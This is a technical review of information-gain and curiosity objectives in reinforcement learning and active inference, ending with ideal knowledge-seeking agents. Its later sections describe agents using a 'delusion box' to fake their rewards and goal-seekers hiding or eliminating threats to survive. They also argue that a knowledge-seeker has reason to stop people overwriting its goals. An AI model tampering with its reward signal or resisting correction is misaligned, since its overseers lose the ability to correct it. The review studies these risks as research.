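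The formula that needs less computation has the same weakness as the one Mantiuk and colleagues used for Dreamer. It measures a shift in beliefs about the latest state, so the agent could keep earning reward from the coin-flip screen. Mazzaglia and colleagues nevertheless report that their agent coped well with random transitions in tests. One possible reason is that training penalises any gap between the two guesses, which may lead the model to leave unpredictable details out of z. That would depend on the environment and settings, and the formula doesn't guarantee it.

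### Efficient Bayesian exploration

By 2025, researchers had several working estimates of information gain but had proved little about how the resulting rewards behave. Caron and colleagues set out to prove more. They also show that with an ensemble, expected information gain is the MAX score.

The earlier proof that the reward eventually vanishes assumes exact Bayesian beliefs and an environment where the next state is a fixed function of the current state and action, plus Gaussian noise. An ensemble only approximates those beliefs, so the guarantee applies to the disagreement among its models only to the extent that the approximation is good.

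The reward can also fade very slowly, so a proof that it fades in the limit doesn't show that it will have faded when training stops. The rate quoted earlier, n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), assumes a Gaussian process, a model that puts a probability distribution directly over functions. With smoothness α = 2 and two input dimensions, the reward falls tenfold when the agent has a thousand times as much data. Half-Cheetah has 26 inputs in the version that Houthooft and colleagues used (20 for the state and 6 for the action), and by the same formula a tenfold fall requires 10¹⁵ times as much data. This figure is pessimistic, since the rate is a worst case for an agent that doesn't choose its data, and Caron and colleagues cite results in which active choice does better.

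Predictive Trajectory Sampling with Bayesian Exploration (PTS-BE) combines planning with task reward. The agent's models predict the next state and the reward. Starting from the current state, PTS-BE uses them to simulate a few possible futures, for example 10 sequences of 100 steps. It adds the expected information gain to the predicted reward at every simulated step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy on these sequences. As the agent acts, it retrains the models on what really happened.

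The models also predict reward, so uncertainty about what earns reward counts towards the bonus. In a maze, this only means finding out where the goal is, but it is a clear example of an information objective that covers how the agent is scored.

Caron and colleagues compared PTS-BE with alternatives on a Mountain Car task with added noise. The noise was uniform in one version and stronger at high speed and near the bottom of the valley in the other. Each agent had 20 runs of 1,000 steps. PTS-BE escaped the valley in 17 runs with uniform noise and 18 with varying noise. When the researchers replaced information gain with the entropy of the forecast, which includes the noise, it escaped in 10 and 8 runs, respectively. With uniform noise, an agent that received the same information-gain bonus but did not plan scored no better than one acting at random.

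Planning alone wasn't enough either. In a set of point mazes, a planner without the bonus did little better than the ordinary algorithm, while a planner with the bonus reached the goal in far fewer steps. The gains came from combining planning with the bonus, at least when experience was limited, which is when planning should help most. Caron and colleagues say their method needs more computation and that simpler bonuses may be good enough when data is easy to collect.

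### Where the estimates break

An ensemble is well calibrated if its networks disagree about as much as the evidence warrants, but nothing in the method ensures this. According to Sekar and colleagues, the networks differ on unfamiliar inputs because they started from different random weights and saw the data in a different order. Networks with the same design can also share a mistake. If all four predict a 0.1 probability that a lamp will light when the true probability is 0.9, they don't disagree, so the agent has no reason to pull the lever and discover the error.

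Disagreement also has an upper limit. *Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains* (2013) explains that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded for a given number of models, and that any practical number is usually far too small for a large domain. The limit for N equally weighted models is log₂ N bits, which is 2.32 bits for five models and 5 bits for 32. If one room would settle three unrelated yes-or-no questions and another would settle ten, disagreement among five models still can't exceed 2.32 bits in either room, so the reward for the second may be no higher.

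How much this matters in practice is unclear. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020) ran MAX with 32 networks and found that its own rival method outperformed MAX as the ensemble shrank. Caron and colleagues saw no appreciable improvement beyond ten networks. They also compared ensembles with Gaussian processes, which have more reliable uncertainty but need far more computation as data accumulates, and found the Gaussian processes only marginally better. That test used a chain of 50 states, so it is weak evidence about environments with many separate things to learn. Other researchers have tried using a single network. *Active Exploration in Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2024) compares a 32-network ensemble with two such methods. One fits a bell curve around some of the trained weights, and the other switches off random parts of the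 network at each forecast.

Another problem is that the model can forget. Exact Bayesian beliefs keep the effect of every past observation, but a neural network may lose what it learned about a place once its training data no longer includes that place. VIME trains its model on a pool of stored transitions, 100,000 in most tasks, and discards the oldest as new ones arrive. An agent that stays away from a place long enough could therefore return and be rewarded again for relearning the same thing. MAX and Plan2Explore add each new transition to a growing dataset, which should reduce the problem, though a small network may still be unable to fit all the data at once.

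The reward also changes as the model learns. When an agent receives a bonus for finding something new, its policy shifts towards that place, but by the time the habit forms, the model has learned what was there and the bonus has gone. Shyam and colleagues call this "over-commitment", because the agent must then unlearn the habit. Planning with the latest model largely avoids the delay. But a planner can exploit errors in the model and head for places that seem informative only because the model's forecasts there are wrong.

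### What reaches the deployed agent

Over-commitment is inefficient, but it also matters because it shows that a policy can keep seeking something after the reward for it has disappeared. Whether similar behavior persists in deployment depends on where designers put the information objective.

In VIME and PTS-BE, the information bonus is part of the reward that trains the final policy. The bonus isn't needed after training, but its effect on the policy's weights remains. If the bonus fades and training continues long enough, the task reward should remove any exploration that lowers the agent's score, but it doesn't discourage exploration that leaves the score unchanged. If training stops while the bonus is still large, or if the method rescales the bonus as VIME does, even exploration that lowers the score may remain. Neither Houthooft and colleagues nor Caron and colleagues tested this directly,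 since they measured returns and exploration during training, not what a finished policy investigates in a new environment.

The surviving habit may also be narrower than curiosity. VIME's policy takes only the current state as input, with no record of the model's uncertainty, so it can learn to go to certain places but not the general rule "investigate whatever is still uncertain". A policy with a memory, trained in many different environments, could learn that rule, since following it would earn a bonus in all of them. A language model is closer to a policy with a memory than to VIME's small network, because its input includes the episode so far.

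Plan2Explore instead keeps the information reward in a separate exploring policy. The task policy starts from scratch and trains only on the task reward, so its training doesn't directly reward the explorer's habits. It inherits the explorer's data and world model, so it may have information it would never have gathered itself. It can still learn to seek information when doing so raises the task reward. The separation would weaken if designers trained the task policy to imitate the explorer or started it from the explorer's weights.

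Finally, the objective can be a score that the agent computes whenever it plans, as MAX does during exploration and active inference planners do by design. If designers deploy the planner with that score switched on, the agent keeps its full disposition to seek information and applies it to any new uncertainty the model can represent. This disposition is also the easiest to find and remove, because the score is an explicit term in the program with a weight that designers can set to zero. But if they freeze the model at deployment and leave the score on, looking at something would no longer reduce the networks' disagreement about it, and the planner would have the same reason to look again every time.

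## What does the epistemic term of active inference add?

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that puts an information objective inside the agent's planner. It comes from the free energy principle, which Karl Friston and others have developed in theoretical neuroscience since the 2000s. Roughly, the principle is that all of an agent's perception and action minimises a single quantity, free energy. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, calls free energy a measure of the fit between the environment and the agent's internal model of it. Researchers use the theory to model human and animal behaviour and to build artificial agents.

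### From free energy to expected free energy

Let s be a hidden state, meaning something the agent can't observe directly, and let q(s) be the agent's belief about it. After an observation o, the free energy of that belief is

F = E[log q(s) − log P(o, s)] = KL(q(s) ‖ P(s | o)) − log P(o)

where the average is over q. This is the surprisal of the observation plus the distance between the agent's belief and the correct posterior. Suppose the lamp from the lever example lights on the first pull. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule has a free energy of 1 bit, which is just the surprisal. An agent that stays at 50/50 has a free energy of 1.737 bits, because its belief is 0.737 bits away from the correct one. Minimising free energy after an observation therefore means updating beliefs correctly.

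Choosing an action is harder because the observation hasn't arrived yet. For each plan π, a fixed sequence of actions, the agent predicts the states and observations that would follow and computes the **expected free energy**:

G(π) = E[log Q(s | π) − log P̃(o, s)]

Q(s | π) is the agent's forecast of the hidden state under plan π, and P̃ is a version of its model biased towards outcomes it prefers. Papers on active inference call π a "policy", although it is a list of actions and not a rule that responds to what the agent sees. The agent favours plans with low G, typically giving each a probability proportional to exp(−G).

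The information term appears when P̃(o, s) is written as P̃(o) Q(s | o, π). P̃(o) contains the preferences, and Q(s | o, π) is the belief the agent would hold after seeing o. The logarithm of the product splits into a sum:

G(π) = −E[log P̃(o)] − E[log Q(s | o, π) − log Q(s | π)]

The second average is the expected information gain, so

G(π) = −E[log P̃(o)] − E[KL(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))]

The first average is the plan's pragmatic value, which is high when the agent expects outcomes it prefers. The second is its **epistemic value**. The agent minimises G, and both values have a minus sign, so it seeks both. *The graphical brain* gives the same formula and lists "value of information" as one name for the epistemic part. That name is misleading because the term measures how far beliefs will move, not how much the agent's choices will improve.

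The two values can be added because preferences are log probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is 0.693 nats. If P̃ makes food e (about 2.72) times as probable as an empty dish, food is worth 1 nat more.

*Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) shows that an active inference agent without preferences maximises information gain, as Lindley's experimenter does. If the agent has preferences but no information term, it maximises expected utility, as in ordinary decision theory.

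### Information about the situation and about the rules

An agent can be uncertain about its current situation or about how the world works. In active inference, the situation is a hidden state and the rules are parameters of the model, usually written θ. When an agent is unsure of both, its information gain splits into

I(o ; s, θ) = I(o ; θ) + I(o ; s | θ)

In the earlier coin-flip screen example, the face now showing is a hidden state and the coin's bias is a parameter. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the first look gives 1 bit of information: 0.279 bits about the bias and 0.721 bits about the face. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the next look still gives 1 bit, but only about 0.007 bits of it concern the bias.

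Rewarding the agent for information about parameters leads it to experiment, and the reward fades as it learns the rules. The reward for information about hidden states leads it to check its surroundings, and returns whenever the situation changes. As with the formula used for Dreamer, this second reward could keep the agent watching the coin forever, unless its designers treated the coin's face as noise in the observation. Whether an episode is a test or real use would also be a hidden state, since it can differ from one episode to the next.

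Designers can include information about hidden states, about parameters, or both. Sajid and colleagues simulate only the hidden-state case and say that the same principles apply to parameters. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) gives the planner separate terms for what it would learn about how states produce observations and about how actions change states.

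### The cue in the T-maze

The standard demonstration uses a T-shaped maze. Food is equally likely to be at the end of the left or right arm, and a cue at the foot of the T shows which. In a simple version, the trial ends when the agent enters an arm, and food earns 1 point. The cue provides 1 bit of information, or 0.693 nats.

| Plan | Expected points if the agent fixes every move in advance | Expected points if it plans to use what it sees | Information before it chooses an arm |
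|---|---|---|---|
| Enter an arm at once | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Visit the cue, then enter an arm | 0.5 | 1 | 1 bit |

An agent that fixes every move in advance chooses between plans such as "left" and "cue, then left". Both succeed half the time, so it has no reason to visit the cue, and any penalty for the detour gives it a reason to skip it. An agent that plans over its beliefs considers what it would do after each possible cue. It expects 1 point instead of 0.5 if it visits the cue, so it goes there, even though its only objective is food.

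Sajid and colleagues compared agents that maximise expected utility, information gain or expected free energy in a T-maze. They report that the utility agent ignored the cue and conclude that seeking utility alone leads to "purely exploitive behavior". But their agents choose among fixed sequences of actions, so the result depends on how the utility agent plans as well as on what it maximises. A utility agent that planned over beliefs would have gone to the cue.

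Now suppose neither arm contains food any longer, but the cue still points left or right at random and the agent's model still treats the cue's direction as a hidden state. The reward maximiser has no reason to visit the cue, however well it plans, but the agent with an epistemic term does, because it can still gain 0.693 nats there. This is a much better test of whether an agent seeks information as an end than the version with food, where the cue is useful and attracts both agents.

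Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, removed the reward signal from FrozenLake, a small grid world with holes in the ice. They found that the active inference agent still sought information to improve its model, whereas a Q-learning agent did not. A third agent, which used Thompson sampling (drawing one plausible model at random and acting as if it were true), behaved much like the active inference agent. So continued exploration after the reward is removed doesn't prove that an agent has an epistemic term, because an agent can also explore as a side effect of acting on random guesses about the world.

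### Does the term follow from the theory?

Advocates of active inference often present curiosity as a consequence of the free energy principle. They argue that an agent which minimises free energy must expect to go on minimising it, so it should choose plans with low free energy in the future. Since it doesn't know what it will observe, it has to minimise an expectation. On this view, information-seeking doesn't need the separate bonus that reinforcement learning researchers add.

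Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept that agents can usefully minimise G but dispute where it comes from. They extend ordinary free energy to future observations by averaging it over what the agent expects to see, and call the result the free energy of the future:

FEF(π) = E[log Q(s | o, π) − log P̃(o, s)]

The free energy of the future differs from G only in containing the belief after the observation, Q(s | o, π), instead of the forecast before it, Q(s | π). This reverses the sign of the information term. An agent that minimised the free energy of the future would seek preferred outcomes while changing its beliefs as little as possible, so the 0.693 nats at the cue would count against going there.

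Subtracting the expected information gain from this quantity gives exactly G. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the epistemic term is "present by construction". They also point out that minimising ordinary free energy keeps surprisal low because free energy is an upper bound on surprisal. The free energy of the future keeps this property for preferred outcomes, but G is normally a lower bound, so minimising it does not guarantee that the quantity it bounds will be low.

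Their alternative is the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it prefers, KL(Q(o, s | π) ‖ P̃(o, s)). It has the same information term, with a clearer motivation, but it also rewards randomness in the observations. If the agent has no preferences, minimising this divergence means maximising the entropy of its forecast, so the agent is drawn to the coin-flip screen even when it treats the face as noise.

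Defenders have since replied with new derivations. Nuijten and van de Laar (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, show that minimising ordinary free energy produces G, plus a penalty for complexity, if designers first add "epistemic priors" to the agent's model. These are extra factors that make informative plans more probable from the outset. The mathematics is then tidier because it treats planning and perception as the same process. But designers choose the priors to produce the information term, so the derivation doesn't explain why an agent should have them.

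*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) similarly argues that what an agent wants from its inferences should not be treated as something it already knows about the world. It turns the drive for information into a constraint, so the drive can switch off when the constraint isn't binding. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) instead describes expected free energy as expected information gain, with preferences added as costs or constraints.

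The sign reversal rules out the stronger claim that minimising free energy automatically makes an agent curious. Someone has to choose G over the alternative or supply the priors that produce it. This matters for explaining brains, but it doesn't change what an artificial agent does once its designers have put G in the planner.

### An approximation to the value of information

Wei compares the behaviour of an agent that minimises G with that of the best possible reward maximiser. He describes the standard active inference planner as open-loop, because it simulates the future as if it will never update its beliefs from what it observes. The best reward maximiser is closed-loop, because it plans to use each observation. The difference in expected reward between open-loop and closed-loop planning is the value of information, which is 0.5 points in the T-maze.

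An open-loop planner can't see that value, and Wei argues that the epistemic term partly makes up for the omission. He proves upper bounds on how much reward each agent loses relative to the best policy. For an open-loop planner without the term, the bound is

ε/(1 − γ) + (C + 1)γRI/(1 − γ)²

where I is the average information gain per step under the best policy, R is the largest reward, γ is the weight on each successive future step, and ε and C measure how far the agent's behaviour is from the best. Adding the epistemic term lowers the bound by (C + 1)I/(1 − γ). With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, this removes a ninth of the part due to information. With γ = 0.99, it removes about 1%, so the guaranteed improvement is small for agents that plan far ahead.

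These bounds limit the worst-case loss, so a smaller bound doesn't prove that the agent loses less. The proof also assumes an information gain of at least 2 nats at every step, nearly three times what the cue in the T-maze provides. Wei calls his assumptions conservative. The theorem supports the idea that information gain can stand in for the usefulness of information, but it doesn't show how well it does so in ordinary tasks.

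The T-maze shows how rough the substitute can be. Suppose food is worth c nats and the detour to the cue reduces reward by d nats. The cue raises the chance of food from one half to certainty, so a closed-loop reward maximiser makes the detour whenever d is less than c/2. The open-loop agent expects the same food from "left" as from "cue, then left", so only the information term can favour the detour. Entering an arm also reveals where the food was, and the agent doesn't update its simulated beliefs after the cue. It therefore counts 1 bit for entering an arm at once and 2 bits for visiting the cue first.

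The extra bit makes the detour worthwhile whenever its penalty d is less than 0.693 nats, whatever the value of the food. If the food is worth 10 nats, the agent refuses a detour with a penalty of 1 nat, although the cue would raise its expected reward by 5 nats. If the food is worth 0.2 nats, the agent accepts a penalty of up to 0.693 nats for a cue that raises its expected reward by 0.1 nats.

A later version of active inference, called "sophisticated", does update the simulated beliefs. In this maze, the agent then expects to learn nothing more from the arm after seeing the cue, so both plans bring 1 bit in total and the agent makes the detour exactly when it should. Wei notes, however, that the score still includes the information term. In general, a planner that already accounts for the usefulness of information is therefore also rewarded for the information itself, and it may neglect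 the task to collect more.

How much the agent neglects the task depends on the strength of its preferences. Wei shows that multiplying all preferences by λ is equivalent to dividing the information term by λ. The scale of the preferences therefore acts as an exploration weight, though active inference papers sometimes present the absence of such a weight as an advantage over reinforcement learning. A designer who raises the value of food from 1 nat to 10 also cuts the weight of information relative to food to a tenth of what it was.

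### When the term doesn't produce curiosity

Including an epistemic term in an agent's objective doesn't guarantee that the agent will explore. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) built neural network agents for a task that involved moving a shape around an image. They tried five definitions of expected free energy and three ways of selecting actions. Only the agents that maximised reward solved the task.

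Champion and colleagues compared two agents that had the same design, except that one maximised reward and the other minimised expected free energy. The reward maximiser kept moving left and right and solved the task. The other agent settled on moving down and gathered too little data about anything else. Its network for predicting the next state was confident only about the effects of moving down.

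Their explanation is that the epistemic term, as implemented, favoured actions for which the predicted state was close to the state inferred from the next image. Repeating one action made it very predictable, which kept this gap small. "Down" was the best action to repeat because its average reward was zero, while the others had negative expected rewards. But a small gap between the beliefs before and after an observation means a small information gain, so the term taught the agent to avoid surprises, the same effect that Millidge and colleagues identified in the free energy of the future. Champion and colleagues conclude that the right formulation of epistemic value for deep networks remains an open question.

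The term can also be correct and have no effect. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021), in *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models*, proved that this happens in a common type of model in which states change linearly, actions add to the state, and all noise is Gaussian. For a single state variable with predicted variance Σ, observed directly with noise variance R, the information gain in nats is

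½ ln((Σ + R)/R)

The action does not appear in this formula. The action changes the predicted state but not either variance, so every plan has the same epistemic value and the agent pursues only its preferred outcomes.

*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) shows that the drive to seek information returns if the sensor is more accurate in some places than in others. In the paper's example, the predicted variance is 2 and the noise variance is 1 + x², where x is the predicted position. Staying at x = 0 gives a noise variance of 1 and an information gain of 0.55 nats. Moving to x = 2 gives a noise variance of 5 and a gain of 0.17 nats. The agent therefore has a reason to stay at x = 0, where its sensor is more accurate.

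Corva is an independent researcher and the work is a preprint, but this example is easy to check by hand. His proof concerns a standard approximation that evaluates the noise at the predicted position, and he leaves open what happens with exact beliefs. Koudahl and colleagues had already found that the information term, taken on its own, can also drive exploration when actions change the dynamics themselves instead of adding to the state. In both cases, the term influences behaviour only if the agent's actions affect how much it can learn.

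### How much curiosity is enough?

If the weight on information matters, designers need some way to set it. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, study an agent that chooses each query x to maximise

β I(s ; (x, y)) − E[h(y)]

where y is the result, h(y) is its estimated cost and β is a "curiosity coefficient". They call curiosity sufficient if β is at least as large as the smallest available ratio of expected cost to information gain. In other words, there must be at least one query whose information, weighted by β, covers its cost. For a cue that provides 0.693 nats at a cost of 0.2, a coefficient of 0.29 is enough.

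Given sufficient curiosity, and costs that help distinguish the true hypothesis from the others, they bound how long the agent needs to learn the truth. For the probability it gives to wrong hypotheses to fall to an average of δ, it is enough to run for

T ≥ βH₀/(Aδ)

steps, where H₀ is the initial entropy of the agent's beliefs, A measures how well the costs separate the hypotheses, and β is the largest coefficient used. The theorem states this for the final step, but the proof in the appendix establishes it only for the average over the run, or for at least one step within it. The gap is probably repairable, because an exact Bayesian agent's probability for the truth does not fall on average as data arrive.

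β is in the numerator, so raising it beyond what is sufficient weakens the guarantee. The same happens with their bound on regret, the total cost of choosing worse queries than the best one. In a simple one-dimensional problem, Li and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.3, 1, 3 and 6. Provided that curiosity was sufficient, smaller coefficients gave lower regret, and large ones wasted queries on information the agent didn't need. In another experiment, agents had to locate sources of pollution with sensors that could saturate. When the readings said less about the source, the agent needed a larger coefficient, but too large a coefficient made its estimates worse.

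The condition is hard to maintain because the information gain of every query approaches zero as the agent becomes certain. The required coefficient therefore grows without limit unless some query's expected cost falls just as fast. Li and colleagues suggest raising the coefficient when the expected gain is small and lowering it as the model becomes more confident, but these conditions usually occur together. They acknowledge that the guarantees may be conservative and can weaken when the model is wrong or the agent sees only part of its environment. "Sufficient curiosity" is therefore a useful guide for a well-specified experiment, but it doesn't yet give designers a specific coefficient for a large agent.

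### A drive that designers usually build in

In most of this work, the designer makes the agent curious by writing expected free energy into the planner, not by training it. Learning changes where the agent expects to find information, but the agent is built to look for it. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* describes expected free energy as "explicitly constructed to elicit information-seeking behavior". Li and colleagues likewise have the designer set the curiosity coefficient.

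In some agents, however, the objective shapes trained weights as well as explicit calculations. The agents that Champion and colleagues built have a critic, a network that learns to score actions. They also describe an earlier agent that searches possible futures for plans with low expected free energy and has a separate network for choosing actions, trained towards the choices the search favours. Such a network could keep a habit of seeking information, as policies trained on an information bonus might, but the failure with "down" shows that it could also learn something quite different from what the formula was meant to encourage.

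Active inference is therefore good evidence about how an agent behaves when its designers give it an explicit information term and a well-specified model, but weaker evidence about how training on information gain changes a policy. Training on outcome reward alone can also produce information-seeking. In the T-maze, a policy that can remember the cue gets more food if it visits the cue first.

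## What would an agent that wanted only knowledge do, and would it be safe?

An active inference agent without preferences acts only on its information term. Since 2011, researchers who study ideal agents have asked what such an agent would do with unlimited computing power. They call it a **knowledge-seeking agent**, a Bayesian agent whose only goal is to learn which environment it is in. No computer could run one in full, but the ideal agent has none of the approximation errors that complicate every result with neural networks. If it behaves badly, the cause must be its objective or its starting beliefs.

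### Two definitions of a knowledge-seeker

The usual starting point is AIXI, an ideal reward-maximising agent that Marcus Hutter defined in the 2000s. AIXI considers every computable environment and gives a prior weight of about 2⁻ⁿ to each one whose shortest program is n bits long. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule and plans to maximise expected reward.

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, objected that AIXI can't be fully autonomous, because a teacher has to define its rewards. He replaced the reward with the goal of exploring the whole world as well as possible, which needs no teacher. A knowledge-seeker doesn't have to divide its time between exploring and using what it knows, as a reward maximiser must, because for it "exploration is exploitation", as Orseau put it in MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013).

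Orseau's agent has a utility of −ξ(h) or, in another version, −log ξ(h), where ξ(h) is the probability it assigned to its whole history h before it started, so it steers towards histories it considered improbable. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) sets out both formulas and explains when they work.

The setting is a world without randomness. The logarithmic version is the surprisal of the whole history, which in such a world equals the information gained. An improbable history therefore indicates that the agent has ruled out many environments.

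Random observations also make a history improbable, even though they rule out nothing if the agent already knows the odds. The 2011 agent is therefore drawn to the coin-flip screen, like an agent rewarded for surprisal. Orseau acknowledged in the same interview that the agent works only in deterministic environments.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, solved this by defining a new agent, KL-KSA, which maximises expected information gain. Its utility at each step is the fall in the entropy of its beliefs:

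u = H(w before) − H(w after)

where w is the agent's probability distribution over environments. On average, this equals the Bayesian surprise, so noise with known odds earns nothing.

Aslanides and colleagues compared the agents in a 10 × 10 maze containing a dispenser that gave rewards at random 75% of the time. In one version, the agents knew everything about the maze except the dispenser's location. The two agents with Orseau's 2011 utilities found it and stayed there, because its rewards were the only randomness left. An observer could easily have mistaken them for reward-seekers, although neither valued reward. KL-KSA had nothing left to learn and wandered at random. In a second version, the agents also had to learn the layout and the probability of reward, and KL-KSA explored considerably more than the others. In one illustrated run, it ignored the dispenser and had discovered over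 90% of the maze by step 440. The agents could plan only six steps ahead, so these results illustrate the definitions but don't test the theorems.

### What a knowledge-seeker learns, and which traps it avoids

An ordinary Bayesian agent learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what an option it has abandoned would lead to. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter show that KL-KSA also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take.

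The reason is easiest to see in Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, which describes a reward maximiser called Inq that explores like a knowledge-seeker. They prove that the expected information gain of a plan is

EIG = Σ w(ν) KL(P_ν ‖ P_ξ)

where the sum is over environments ν, P_ν is what environment ν predicts under that plan, and P_ξ is the agent's overall forecast. No term is negative, so the term for the true environment μ can't exceed the total. Dividing by w(μ) gives

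KL(P_μ ‖ P_ξ) ≤ EIG / w(μ)

If the most informative plan of a given length would yield 0.01 bits and the agent gives the true environment a probability of 0.1, its forecast for any plan of that length is at most 0.1 bits from the correct one. The probability of the true environment stays above some positive value, so an agent with no more information to gain knows roughly what every plan would do. The proof requires that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and that its prior have finite entropy, so that there is only a finite amount to learn.

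Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter also show that KL-KSA avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. This makes sense because a trapped agent can't learn anything elsewhere. Suppose a one-way door leads to a room with 3 bits of information, while 5 bits remain outside. An agent that goes in at once learns only 3 bits, but it could learn all 8 by exploring outside first. It will do so if it values later information as highly as earlier information.

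But the agent will eventually go in, when nothing else is left to learn. Its caution also depends on its beliefs, since no agent can avoid a trap that looks exactly like a safe option. A knowledge-seeker protects its future learning as well as its beliefs allow, but that doesn't guarantee it will stay out of danger.

### The delusion box

An agent that can act on the world can usually also act on its own sensors. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) represent this with a "delusion box", which sits between the environment and the agent and can replace any observation before the agent receives it. The box initially passes everything on unchanged. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. They assume the agent has explored enough to believe the box exists, and consider what four kinds of agent would do with it.

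| Agent | Source of utility | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward number in its observations | Show the highest reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that match a goal, the sooner the better | Show the shortest sequence that matches |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next observation | Show a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Histories that its prior made improbable | No lasting use |

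For the reward-seeker, let p be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Programming the box to show a constant reward of 1 is worth at least p. Leaving the box alone is worth at most p r̄ + (1 − p), since a world without a box pays at most 1 per step. The agent will therefore use the box once

p > 1/(2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. The goal-seeker has a much lower threshold when its goal is far away, because its utility halves with each step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten real actions but faking it takes only three observations, the goal-seeker will use the box once p exceeds 1/128.

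The prediction-seeker makes errors while it works out which environment it is in. It needs to make fewer errors to establish that there is a box than to learn everything about the world behind it. Once it is confident that the box exists, it can use the box to show itself a predictable sequence and never make another error, but it will no longer receive any information from the world.

The knowledge-seeker gains nothing lasting from observations it has written itself. Every environment with a box predicts them equally well, so they can't help it work out which of these environments it is in. For that, it needs observations from the real one. Ring and Orseau claim only that it "will not consistently use" the box, so it might still try it. Their argument is about an agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect one that is still learning to behave similarly.

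The case is stronger for an agent that maximises expected information gain. Transforming an observation can't increase the information it carries about a hypothesis (the data processing inequality), so the box can at best leave the agent's information gain unchanged.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments are written formally but aren't complete proofs. He adds that knowledge-seekers have very specialised utility functions, while designers will want agents that do many other things. He proposes instead that an agent infer a model of the world from its observations and calculate utility from the model. For example, he cares about his dogs while they are out of sight and judges their happiness from his beliefs about where they are, so a film of happy dogs wouldn't satisfy him. Such an agent has a reason to keep its model accurate, because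 it needs the model to pursue its goals. Hibbard demonstrates this with two simple examples but gives no general proof, and the designer must know enough about the environment to specify what the agent should value in it. Still, the examples show that an agent doesn't have to value knowledge above all else to avoid deluding itself.

The argument also depends on where the agent's utility comes from. The reward-seeker receives its reward through an input that the box can change, whereas the knowledge-seeker calculates its utility from its complete history, which nothing in the model can edit. In practice, designers usually calculate an information bonus in the training code and pass it to the learning algorithm as a number. An agent that could change that number would be in the same position as the reward-seeker, even though the number was meant to measure information.

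### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far, the agents have risked nothing by using the box, because nothing could destroy them. Ring and Orseau next place the agent's code inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it. For comparison, they add a survival agent, whose utility is 1 when its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

The reward-seeker can now set the box to show the highest reward forever, as long as nobody changes its code. Ring and Orseau examine a special case in which the environment can only replace it with a "simpleton" that sets the box to show zero. The best reward-seeker then behaves exactly like the best survival agent, because only a change to its code can lower its reward.

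The other two agents that use the box face a conflict. The goal-seeker may look for a safe state before it uses the box, which Ring and Orseau suggest could involve hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeker needs information about dangers to survive, but gathering that information leads to prediction errors.

Ring and Orseau argue that the knowledge-seeker can't be reduced to a survival agent. They use a closely related agent that has a utility of 1 whenever its prediction is wrong. This agent must stay intact, because a rewritten agent would receive only predictable input, but it must also keep finding things it can't predict. The threat of death makes the knowledge-seeker more timid, but it still investigates the real world. They conclude that the knowledge-seeker may be the most suitable design for artificial general intelligence.

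The knowledge-seeker passes their test, which is whether an agent behaves as its designers specified, but people who have to live with the agent need more than that. In this model, a person who wants to correct the agent's goals is part of an environment that might overwrite its code. A knowledge-seeker has a reason to prevent this, because a replacement might stop learning, so it also has a reason to find out who could overwrite it. Orseau counted the agent's independence from a teacher as an advantage, but it also means that nobody can steer the agent by rewarding it differently.

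### Why thorough exploration can be fatal

Some reward maximisers explore like knowledge-seekers to meet a demanding standard called asymptotic optimality. The strong form requires that the agent's expected reward in every computable environment eventually approach the best it could achieve from its current position. The weak form requires this only on average over time. Inq meets the strong form, and another agent, BayesExp, meets the weak one. BayesExp switches to KL-KSA's policy for a while whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time.

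Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. In a dangerous environment, that event could be the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, since an agent that can't reach any dangerous state has lost much of what it could do. A similar, slightly weaker theorem covers weakly optimal agents.

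The proof considers an arbitrary course of action, however foolish, in a situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent tries it a hundred times and then gives up for good. There is a computable environment that has looked identical so far but would pay the highest reward forever after the hundred-and-first attempt. An agent that never makes this attempt would fail to be optimal in that environment, so it must keep trying. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, then its probability of surviving n attempts is at most

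(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1%, this is 37% after a hundred attempts and about 0.004% after a thousand. One of the authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he could never find out.

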